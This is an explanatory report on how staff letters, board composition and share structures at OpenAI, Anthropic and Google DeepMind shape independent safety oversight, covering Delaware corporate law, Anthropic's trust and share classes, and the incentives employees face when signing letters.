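# Employee pressure and board composition in AI companies: how staff letters affect safety oversight

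## What staff letters ask of a board, and how to judge the result

Employees at companies that build advanced AI have often tried to change how those companies govern themselves. They have resigned in public, walked out and organised unions, but their most visible tool is the staff letter, in which several current or former employees make demands of a company, its board or a government. The board is the group of directors who hold legal authority over a company and appoint and remove its chief executive. At frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general AI models, the board may have the last word on whether a risky model goes on sale. Who sits on the board and what its members are told therefore matter for safety as well as for business.

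Staff have asked boards for different things. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors reinstated him and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of frontier developers, eleven of them from OpenAI, wanted boards to hear more about what managers were doing. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) asked for an anonymous channel for staff to raise concerns about risk with directors. In October 2026 three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to its Safety and Security Committee, the board-level committee that oversees safety decisions. *OpenAI cannot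 make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026) urged the company to keep its promise to place outside auditors inside the organisation.

The letters may differ partly because of how many people signed them. Almost everyone signed in 2023, but only thirteen people did in 2024 and three in 2026, so the later letters could reflect a minority view that the first one obscured. Even so, the 2023 signatories wanted to undo a check on management that directors had just used, while the later ones wanted more such checks. The signatories of 2023 and 2026 both appealed to OpenAI's mission. It is unclear whether this kind of pressure strengthens or weakens independent safety oversight, meaning review of safety decisions by people who have the information and power to stop them and no personal stake in the result.

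### What a board does, and for whom

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages a corporation's business or directs the people who do, and it normally decides by majority vote. It can delegate nearly all its powers to a committee of one or more directors, though a committee cannot rewrite the bylaws. So a safety committee might have authority to halt a model's release or might only give advice, and an outsider cannot tell which from its name.

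The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes two duties that directors owe the corporation. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before deciding and to read critically what management gives them. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders, not in their own interests. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision that directors made carefully, in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even if it later looks foolish. Only gross negligence breaches the duty of care. The rule applies whether or not a decision favors safety, so it protects a board that dismisses a chief executive as readily as one that approves a risky release after a decent briefing.

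Loyalty also includes good-faith efforts to ensure the company has policies for obeying the law and that senior managers follow them. This duty covers less of what can go wrong with AI than with drugs or pollution because, as Hilton and colleagues point out, regulations did not yet cover many of the risks that worried them in 2024.

Directors' aims should depend on the company's legal form. In an ordinary corporation, they should look for the lawful course that best serves stockholders. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors meet that duty if their decision is informed, disinterested, and not so bad that nobody of sound judgment would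 approve it.

In July 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled for the first time on the duties of directors of public benefit corporations. The company had agreed to a financing that took two existing investors from about 25 per cent of its stock to nearly 85 per cent once their debt converted into shares. Current and former stockholders sued the directors who had negotiated it, and the judge dismissed the claims. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, explains that directors of an ordinary corporation must seek the best value for stockholders when they sell control, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation must keep balancing all the interests they are responsible for.

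Directors of an AI company therefore have room to put safety ahead of money, but it is much harder to make them do so. Only stockholders who together own at least 2 per cent of the shares (or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less) can sue over the balancing duty. The duty gives no claim to people the company might harm. A group of long-serving staff could perhaps meet the threshold, but they would be suing as stockholders, not as employees. The plaintiffs in the 2026 case were complaining about money, so the ruling leaves open how a court would treat a complaint that directors had neglected the public benefit.

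A nonprofit has no stockholders, and its directors serve a charitable mission. Depending on the bylaws, the existing board, voting members, or a named person or body may choose the directors. California, which calls its nonprofit charities "public benefit corporations", requires at least 51 per cent of a charity's directors to be "disinterested". According to the California Attorney General's guide for charities, paid employees and their spouses do not qualify. The guide also suggests that it may be wise to keep employed officers off the board, since they depend on the charity for their living and the board has to supervise them. California wrote these rules for its own charities and OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, but the reasoning is relevant to any proposal for a staff director. California's Attorney General can also sue charity directors who breach their duties, and no public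 official has a closely equivalent power over the board of a for-profit public benefit corporation.

None of these forms gives staff a vote by virtue of their employment. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, stockholders elect directors, normally with one vote per share, and in a corporation without stock the members vote. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove directors as well. An engineer who owns voting shares can vote them, but one person's holding is small compared with a large investor's. Delaware does not have codetermination, the legal system in Germany and several other European countries under which workers elect some of a company's directors.

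AI staff can instead leave. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) describes pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers, and quotes an OpenAI investor's view that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people. The ability to leave gives staff real bargaining power, but most of it belongs to those whom rival companies most want to hire.

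### From removing directors to changing one policy

Staff demands differ in how far they reach into the board. The list below runs from the deepest reach to the shallowest.

- Remove directors. OpenAI's staff threatened in November 2023 to leave "unless all current board members resign", in the text that appears in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*.
- Name new directors. The same signatories wanted two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd". An independent director is one with no employment or material financial tie to the company that could sway their judgment.
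- Reserve a seat for an employee. The organisers of the Google walkout over sexual harassment asked for an employee representative on the board, as Fortune (2018) reported that week.
- Grant observer status, which lets a person attend meetings and read the papers without a vote. None of the best-known staff letters asks for this, but Microsoft obtained it at OpenAI, as an investor, after the 2023 dispute.
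- Open a reporting line to directors. The anonymous channel in the 2024 letter is the clearest case.
- Create an outside body, such as an ethics board or a team of auditors. Korbak, Wang and Balesni's request for embedded auditors belongs here, and so does the 2024 signatories' wish to take concerns to "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise".
- Change a single policy. In 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to refuse the Pentagon permission to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

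The demands that sound most drastic are not always the hardest to meet legally. Removing directors sounds the most drastic, but a director can resign at any time by giving notice, so the directors could have met the 2023 signatories' demand the same day. Creating an employee seat takes more drafting. Delaware law permits it, since a company's charter or bylaws can set qualifications for directors and a charter can let one class of stock elect its own, but someone with the power to amend those documents must be willing to do so. Changing reporting lines requires only the board's agreement, and managers can often change a policy without involving the board.

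Companies may well find the shallower demands easier to grant for that reason. A year after the Google walkout, the Los Angeles Times (2019) compared the organisers' demands with the company's response. Google had promised to look into revamping its harassment reporting process and to set up a team for complaints. It had not changed the chief diversity officer's position, although the organisers wanted that officer to make recommendations directly to the board, and it had not responded to the demand for an employee seat on the board. One company's record proves little, but it is a reason to check each demand in a letter separately before calling the letter a success.

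Some letters bypass the board. "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories, so the statement is hard to read as staff pressure on managers.

### Four tests

A company can meet a staff demand in full without improving its safety oversight. Four tests help to tell whether oversight has improved.

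One test is whether the overseer gets the information. Delaware law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's own officers and employees. Some such rule is unavoidable because no director can check everything, but it lets a board meet its duties while knowing little beyond what management chose to show it. Safety staff often know more. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed the 2024 letter, wants a way to raise concerns that does not depend on trusting the company to handle them by itself.

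One test of the result is whether the overseer can stop a decision. A board observer may read that a model failed its safety evaluations and still have no vote on releasing it. Auditors and reporting lines can't stop a decision either, unless the person who receives the reports has authority to act and is willing to use it.

One test of an overseer is whether they have a stake in the result, which is a stricter standard than legal independence. In a public benefit corporation, owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest over how to balance profit against the public benefit, so a director with a large shareholding could count as disinterested when voting on a costly delay. An employee director (a voting board member who is chosen by the workforce or holds a seat reserved for an employee) has a salary at stake and usually shares as well.

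One test of the arrangement is whether it would survive the next dispute. Korbak, Wang and Balesni were asking OpenAI to honour a commitment Altman had made in public on 12 September 2026, less than a month earlier, to give independent evaluators lasting access much like an employee's. They feared the company would use their dismissal as a pretext for retreating from it. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken on safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information. On either account, the three believed they were working within the company's customs, and those customs did not protect them. A right in a charter is harder to withdraw than a custom or a chief executive's promise, though whoever can amend the charter can still withdraw it.

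Boards tend to have trouble being both well informed and independent, because the people who know most about a model's failings work for the company. Directors with no stake in the company depend on those employees, or on their managers, for information. Putting staff on the board makes it better informed but somewhat less independent. A board of outsiders knows less, so it needs a way to hear from staff that managers cannot block.

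### What the evidence can establish

Governing documents, such as charters, bylaws and trust agreements, are the best evidence of formal power, including who may appoint a director and whether a committee may block a release, but poor evidence of what happens when somebody tries to use that power. OpenAI's board had the authority to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and did so. By early December he was chief executive again, and Bret Taylor, whom the staff had suggested as a director, was chair of a new board (OpenAI, 2023).

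Economic and legal theory can explain why a researcher with valuable shares might resist a delay, or why an investor might prefer a compliant board, but it does not show that any particular person acted for that reason.

Cases show the order of events but rarely the causes. During 2026, OpenAI moved from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it, including a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an auditing bill in California. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped push the company in that direction. A spokesperson acknowledged plenty of internal debate but attributed the change to what the company was seeing in its own technology. People close to the AI companies also pointed to executives adapting as political backlash grew and safety incidents drew scrutiny. All of these could have contributed, and the order of events cannot show how much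 each did. The cases that reach the press are also an unrepresentative sample, since a concern that managers settle quietly never becomes an open letter.

Studies of employee directors in other industries come closer to measuring cause, because they can compare many firms with and without worker representation. They estimate average effects on outcomes such as wages, investment and profit. A finding that worker directors do not reduce investment would answer one common objection to them, but it would not show whether an employee director at an AI company would vote to hold back a dangerous model if the delay reduced the value of their own shares.

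## Governing documents: who appoints the directors

Employees at the largest frontier developers have almost no formal role in choosing directors. A charity appoints OpenAI's board. At Anthropic, a trust chooses some directors and seven co-founders choose the rest. Two founders hold most of the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. None of the three companies reserves a board seat for an employee.

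### OpenAI: a charity appoints the board

OpenAI consists of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, which develops and sells the models. It took this form in October 2025, after former employees and others had campaigned against an earlier plan. The Foundation kept control because it appoints every director on the company's board, according to Fortune (2026), and it can replace them at any time. The Foundation's own directors choose their successors.

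At the restructuring, the Foundation held about 26 per cent of OpenAI's stock and Microsoft about 27 per cent. Other investors, together with current and former employees, held the remaining 47 per cent. Staff shares carry a claim on OpenAI's profits, but the Foundation still appoints the board. Microsoft has neither a board seat nor an observer, having given up its observer status in July 2024.

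The restructuring needed the acquiescence of two attorneys general, who oversee charities in their states. Kathy Jennings of Delaware issued a statement of no objection, and Rob Bonta of California signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. Both attached conditions. The ones that matter most for safety oversight are these:

- The Foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
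- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and must leave stockholders' financial interests out of account.
- The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the Foundation. It can require safeguards and can halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, where the chair is only an observer.
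- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, must have no seat on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The condition on safety questions is stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance competing interests, but it may be hard to enforce. A release date is both a commercial and a safety question, and a director who votes for an early release can always say they did so for the mission.

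The Safety and Security Committee can stop a decision, a power most oversight bodies lack. In 2025 it had four members, led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. A group that small has to rely on what OpenAI's managers and researchers tell it, so it is a sensible body for staff to write to, as the three dismissed researchers did in October 2026.

The OpenAI Foundation's independence is open to question. Fortune reports that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board. The people meant to supervise the company's directors are therefore mostly supervising themselves. The law professor Jesse Fried told the magazine that Altman had selected the current board himself. The Foundation also has a financial interest, because its stake in the company pays for its charitable work. If a long delay to a model lowered OpenAI's value, the Foundation would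 have less to give away. That gives its directors a reason to avoid such delays, though probably a weaker one than owning shares themselves would.

### Anthropic before its public offering

Anthropic was a private company until November 2026, and its board had seven seats. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out from the company's charter who filled them. Common stockholders elected two directors, chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei. Holders of voting preferred stock, which investors in private companies usually buy, elected Yasmin Razavi. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees held no equity in Anthropic, had the right to elect the other four.

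In early October 2026, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held three of the four board seats the trust fills. The fourth had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest.

The vacancy mattered because Anthropic's charter let the chief executive break a tied board vote, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. Suppose that Anthropic's safety staff advised against releasing a model, and the board split 3–3, with the three trust directors against release and the Amodeis and Razavi for it. A tied vote would normally fail, but Dario Amodei could have broken the tie and approved the release. If the trust had filled its fourth seat and the new director had also opposed the release, the board would have rejected it 4–3.

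While the seat was empty, the trust's directors could not block something the chief executive wanted unless they won over Daniela Amodei or Razavi. The chief executive's shares alone probably would not have counted as a conflict of interest that barred him from breaking the tie. The trust could have solved this by filling the seat, as loops urged. But even a full board drops back to six voters if one of the trust's directors has to sit out a decision.

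The example also assumes that the trust's directors vote together, which they don't have to do. Once in office, they owe their duties to the company, and nothing in the public record shows that they act as a bloc.

### What the public offering changed

Anthropic filed for a public offering on 26 October 2026 and closed it on 20 November, announcing that day that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The company also adopted a new set of share classes, which its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes.

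| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary stockholders, including the co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company that seven co-founders own (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
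| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

The general vote now elects three of the seven directors and the trust elects four (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*, citing the final prospectus). With 50.1 per cent of that vote, the co-founders can fill all three seats without anyone else's support, so they and the trust together can choose the whole board. Investors have lost the seat that preferred stockholders used to fill.

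The trust's majority may be slightly less secure than it looks, because Zinner notes that one of its four seats carries an additional approval requirement. If the trust could not obtain that approval, it would have chosen three of the seven directors.

The co-founders hold their power as a group. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the seven members of the company that holds the Class F share: the two Amodeis, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann is not a member, but Anthropic told Dina (2026), for *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, that it was still fair to call him a co-founder. While all seven remain, any four can direct the share, so the Amodeis need two of the others. If no majority agrees, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes,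 and ordinary stockholders in effect decide.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the group for 90 days. Class A holders would then decide the general vote, while the trust would keep its majority because its share has no expiry date. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) therefore expects the founders to run the company as long as they stay and the trust to run it afterwards.

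The board would also change at that point, with directors divided into three groups of similar size and serving three-year terms, according to a Reuters article in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Companies once favoured such staggered boards as a defence against hostile takeovers, because a buyer cannot replace all the directors at one meeting. Delaware's default rule adds to this protection by letting stockholders remove the directors of a staggered board only for cause, and the protection would apply whether or not the board was careful.

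### A vote for employees

Anthropic's Class E stock comes closest to giving staff a formal voice at any of these companies. Anthropic issues the stock, which has no financial value, to employees other than the co-founders. It carries no right to elect directors. Holders can use it to vote only on specified protections in the company's governance, so it gives them no say over whether to release a model or how much to spend on safety research.

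Even so, it could matter in a dispute between management and the trust. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees could then be a safeguard, because founders who wanted to weaken the trust would have to persuade them first. But Anthropic's employees could also side with the founders, as OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board in November 2023. Their votes would then weaken independent oversight.

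It is hard to predict whether Anthropic's staff would support the trust. They may care more about it than OpenAI's staff cared about their board, because the company has told recruits for years that the trust is part of its mission. But they also own stock that could fall if the trust delayed a product.

### Who chooses the trustees

A trust with five trustee positions has the power to elect most of Anthropic's directors. One position was vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Zinner reports that existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee, and that trustees serve one-year terms they can renew without limit.

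The four trustees in October 2026 were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. They have experience running large institutions and advising governments, but none made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. That description of its members seems fair, though their lack of a safety research background may matter less if they choose directors who know the field or know whom to ask.

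The trustees hold no equity in the company, which strengthens their independence, but they can leave the trust to work for it. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the fifth position fell vacant in August 2026 because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that the prospect of a job influenced anything Cuéllar did as a trustee. But even with a ban on equity, a trustee who might one day work for the company has something to lose by opposing its managers.

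Because the trust controls a majority of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual requirement for an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, according to KSL. The committee receives advance notice of new trustees, which gives her a chance to object before the trustees decide but does not give her a veto.

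Sources disagree about how far the trust can stop a particular decision. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), says the trust has the authority to block important decisions. But Popular AI points out that Anthropic's filing denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The charter may reconcile the two accounts. According to loops, Anthropic had to notify the trust before it took certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees could then press their directors to oppose the step, or replace directors who would not. This gives the trust real power, but using it takes time, and it works only if the board gets to decide before management acts.

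Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official. The trust had appointed both. So an employee with a concern about a model could approach two directors who did not depend on the founders for their positions.

### Google DeepMind and its rivals

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, now controls it. Alphabet's stockholders elect its directors every year. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten, and Class C shares carry none. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, own most of the Class B shares, which gives them slightly more than half of all the votes. If they agree, they can elect or remove any Alphabet director. Other stockholders have repeatedly proposed one vote per share, and the founders'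 votes have been enough to defeat these proposals each time.

A DeepMind researcher who wanted to change who oversees the laboratory would have to persuade Page, Brin or directors who owe their seats to them. Alphabet has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust, and it is an ordinary corporation, not a public benefit corporation.

Meta has a similar design, but Mark Zuckerberg alone controls it, holding about 60 per cent of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Microsoft gives every share one vote and has no controlling stockholder, so large investment funds have the most influence over its board. xAI gave up its benefit corporation status in 2024 and in February 2026 became part of SpaceX, where Elon Musk controls most of the votes.

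### Why staff shares carry little weight

Many employees of these companies own stock worth a lot of money, but it mostly doesn't give them influence over the board. The reasons differ between companies.

Some staff shares have no votes. Alphabet pays its employees largely in Class C stock, so a DeepMind engineer can own valuable Alphabet shares and still have no vote at its annual meeting. At OpenAI, the Foundation has the right to appoint the directors, so staff holdings don't affect who is chosen.

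Other staff shares carry votes, but a larger block outweighs them. At Anthropic, an employee with Class A shares can vote for three directors. Even if every Class A holder, including all the staff, opposed the founders' candidates, the founders would win by 50.1 per cent to 49.9. In practice the gap would be wider, because each co-founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic warned investors in its filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

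Even where shares carry equal votes, as at Microsoft, staff holdings are spread over many people. A large fund can decide how to vote in one meeting, but employees who want to pool their votes have to find one another and agree on a candidate, in view of their managers.

Large investors face the same restrictions at Anthropic. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent, but both hold Class N shares, which do not vote on general matters. The chip and computing companies that bought stock privately in November 2026 also hold Class N shares, but they can apply pressure in other ways. Zinner describes contracts that let suppliers set conditions on when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent, though he adds that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. Employees can also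 apply pressure by threatening to leave. When neither group can vote directors out, contracts and resignations may matter more than stockholder meetings.

### Arguments over founder and trust control

Supporters of founder control want to protect the company from investors. Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes before 2026. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company was preparing to give them some to insulate them from outside shareholder pressure. Public investors can sell within seconds and may punish a company for one bad quarter. A founder with a secure majority can accept a costly delay without worrying that stockholders will vote in someone less patient. Anthropic also argued in its filing, quoted by KSL, that the co-founders were "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

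Investors have often done well under such arrangements. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have gone public in the United States since 1980. Those with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But this may be because strong founders are the ones who can insist on extra votes. The figures also measure returns to stockholders, which are very little evidence of whether founders handle dangerous products with more care.

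The argument wrongly assumes that only investors might want to hurry. The Amodeis run Anthropic, compete with OpenAI and Google, and each own Class A shares worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. All seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which reduces their personal stake but leaves each of them with billions. Founder control makes Anthropic more independent of its investors, but it doesn't make safety oversight independent of management.

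Anthropic describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body that works to hold the company to its mission. The trust's structure partly supports that description. Its members gain nothing when the share price rises, they can remove the directors they appoint, and no one can acquire their power by buying ordinary shares.

Critics object that the public has been unable to verify much of this. Days before the offering documents appeared, the article in Bilanz called the trust opaque and noted that Anthropic had not disclosed the provisions that govern it. The key documents were the trust agreement, which sets out how the trust works, and a voting agreement to which the trust appeared to be a party. The voting agreement may have bound the trust to appoint directors in certain ways, according to loops. The prospectus later described how trustees take office and how long they serve.

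Secrecy made it hard to judge whether the trust could survive a dispute. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. loops found no such mechanism in the charter and inferred that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement. An employee who joined Anthropic because of the trust could not have learned from the charter alone who could dismantle it.

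Investors have a different complaint, which is that founder votes and the trust together leave public stockholders with little say over strategy. Kahn mentions critics who make this point. This is not obviously bad for safety oversight, since stockholders might well use more influence to demand faster releases. But it removes one group that could dismiss reckless managers, which would matter if the founders and the trust were both wrong.

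Fried objects to the whole idea of appointing guardians to protect a mission. In a paper that Fortune describes, he argues that such guardians have both harmed investors and undermined the missions themselves. He thinks OpenAI's present directors are no more constrained than the directors of 2023 were, although he doubts that they will do anything drastic soon. That freedom is partly a point in the guardians' favour, because a board that cannot act against management is a weak safeguard. But legal freedom was not enough in 2023, when the staff's threat to leave proved stronger than the directors' right to dismiss Altman.

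## Theory: what staff and investors stand to gain or lose

A threat to leave works only if the departures would hurt the company and its leaders believe that staff would go. The usual terms come from the economist Albert Hirschman, who wrote in 1970 that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Managers who lose staff learn that something is wrong, but they may not learn what it is. Complaints give them more detail, but complaining takes effort, can bring reprisals, and usually requires people to organise.

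The possibility of exit can strengthen voice, because managers have more reason to listen to someone who could leave. Actual departures tend to weaken it, since the people who care most about a problem are often the first to go. *Exit strategies*, in strategy+business, relates Hirschman's observation that most managers would rather see critics leave than argue with them, so competing firms can end up exchanging critics without any firm improving.

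Seven OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Their exit gave OpenAI a competitor that advertised its caution, and left OpenAI with fewer of the people most likely to object to its later decisions.

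### Why some staff are hard to replace

Reporting from 2026 suggests that very few people can do the most valuable work at a frontier developer. 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese report on the hiring war, quotes a headhunter who thinks about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of building a model. In IT之家's *硅谷AI抢人大战，光砸钱已经不够用了* (2026), the head of recruiting at Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, describes looking for the 50 people in the world who can do a particular job well.

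Some of what these researchers know is hard to write down, such as how to mix the training data, which tricks help, and which experiments have failed. When a researcher moves to a rival, the old employer loses that knowledge and the rival gains it. The Chinese commentator 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, argues that this explains the size of the pay packages, because companies bid according to what they would lose if a rival got the researcher, which can be far more than the researcher's own output is worth.

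The bids are large. OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of 110 staff in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, about £2.3 million each, according to Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*. Most of this was stock, with £168 million in shares and £87 million in salaries, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), which adds that researchers received the largest packages.

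Most employees are not among the 50 or the 200, and a company could replace any one of them within months, though it could not replace nearly all of them in a week. So a letter can be strong because a few signatories are extremely scarce, or because so many people sign that the company could not function without them. OpenAI's letter of November 2023 had both advantages. The second is harder to get as companies grow. About 97 per cent of OpenAI's staff signed. The same share of Anthropic's workforce, which Nolan puts at more than 5,000, would be at least 4,850 people.

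### How shares tie staff to the company's value

AI companies pay staff largely in shares, and the terms of those shares affect how freely staff can speak or leave.

Vesting is how an employee earns the right to keep shares over time. A conventional schedule in the technology industry lasts four years, with a quarter of the grant vesting after the first year and the rest in instalments. An employee who leaves or loses the job usually forfeits any unvested shares. The median researcher at Anthropic had a tenure of 0.8 years, according to figures that 宁明亮Seerning cites. Under a conventional schedule, more than half of its researchers could still have lost their entire first grant.

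Vested shares in a private company are still hard to turn into cash because they have no public market. Staff can sell some of them in a tender offer, an organised sale to investors at a set price. Wilson (2026) reported in *AI liquidity* that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026. Staff are probably most sensitive to bad news just before such a sale, when a dispute could lower the price or make the investors withdraw. OpenAI's employees were in that position in November 2023. After a sale, someone who has sold a few million dollars of stock can more easily quit or risk annoying the chief executive.

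After a public listing, a company's share price changes throughout the day. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and closer to $1 trillion by 28 November 2026, Nolan reports. An employee with $2 million of stock at that first close would have had about $1.1 million left. Underwriters often bar staff from selling for some months after a listing, which leaves many employees unable to sell during such a fall. Once they can sell, they can move their savings elsewhere and depend less on the company. Until then, if employees argue for delaying a product, the value of their own shares can show them what investors think of the delay.

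### What one signature is worth

An invented example shows why it may be much easier to sign a letter that rescues a company than one that criticises it.

Suppose an employee holds $2 million of equity in a company in crisis. If the company collapses, the equity loses 80 per cent of its value, or $1.6 million. Staff are circulating a letter that might prevent the collapse, and one more signature raises the chance of rescue by 0.1 percentage points. Signing is worth $1,600 to the employee on average, a good return for a minute's work. If 700 signatures each had the same effect, they would raise the chance of rescue by 70 percentage points, and each signatory with the same equity would be $1.12 million better off on average.

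Suppose a safety researcher at the same company has $5 million of unvested equity and is considering signing a letter that accuses management of rushing a release. If the researcher sees a 2 per cent chance of being dismissed for signing, the expected cost is $100,000 in lost equity. Everybody shares the benefit, a somewhat safer model, so the researcher gets only a tiny part of it.

The calculations change if staff have a guaranteed job elsewhere or many co-signers. This example assumes that the new job would replace three quarters of whatever the employee lost and would make the threat to leave more believable, so that each signature on the rescue letter would have five times the effect. It also assumes that once hundreds have signed, one more signature has a tenth of its original effect, and the chance of dismissal for signing the critical letter falls to 0.1 per cent.

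| Situation | Expected gain from signing the rescue letter | Expected cost of signing the critical letter |
|---|---|---|
| No job offer, few co-signers | $1,600 | $100,000 |
| Guaranteed job elsewhere | $2,000 | $25,000 |
| Hundreds of co-signers | $160 | $5,000 |
| Both | $200 | $1,250 |

Job offers and co-signers matter less to the employee who signs the rescue letter. That employee had little to fear anyway, because if the letter succeeds, the people in charge afterwards will be grateful to those who signed. Job offers and co-signers matter much more to the critic, who is annoying the people already in charge. Together they reduce the critic's expected cost by a factor of 80, though the critic still makes no money by signing.

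The numbers are arbitrary, and real employees do not work out expected values before signing a letter. A critic might put the risk of dismissal far above 2 per cent after seeing colleagues lose their jobs, as OpenAI's staff did in 2026. Someone on a work visa could also lose the right to stay in the country. Still, the example suggests that the number of signatures on a letter is a poor measure of how strongly staff agree with it. Thirteen signatures on a critical letter could reflect more conviction than several hundred on a letter that protects everyone's shares.

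### What investors can do

Investors have some ways to influence a company that do not depend on winning a vote of stockholders.

Investors can negotiate for a board seat or an observer's place, but they may not keep it. Microsoft no longer has an observer at OpenAI, and Anthropic's preferred stockholders lost their seat when the company went public.

Investors can also ask for consent rights, which are contract or charter terms that require their approval before the company takes certain steps, typically selling the company, issuing shares that rank above theirs, or amending the charter. These rights let investors block a change but not start one. They usually protect investors' financial interests, so they would matter more to a board that wanted to restructure the company than to one that wanted to delay a model's release.

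Investors can have influence even when no contract grants it, because frontier developers need a great deal of capital. A company that expects to raise more next year has to consider how potential investors will view the decisions it makes now. A board that dismisses a popular chief executive during a funding round may lose the funding.

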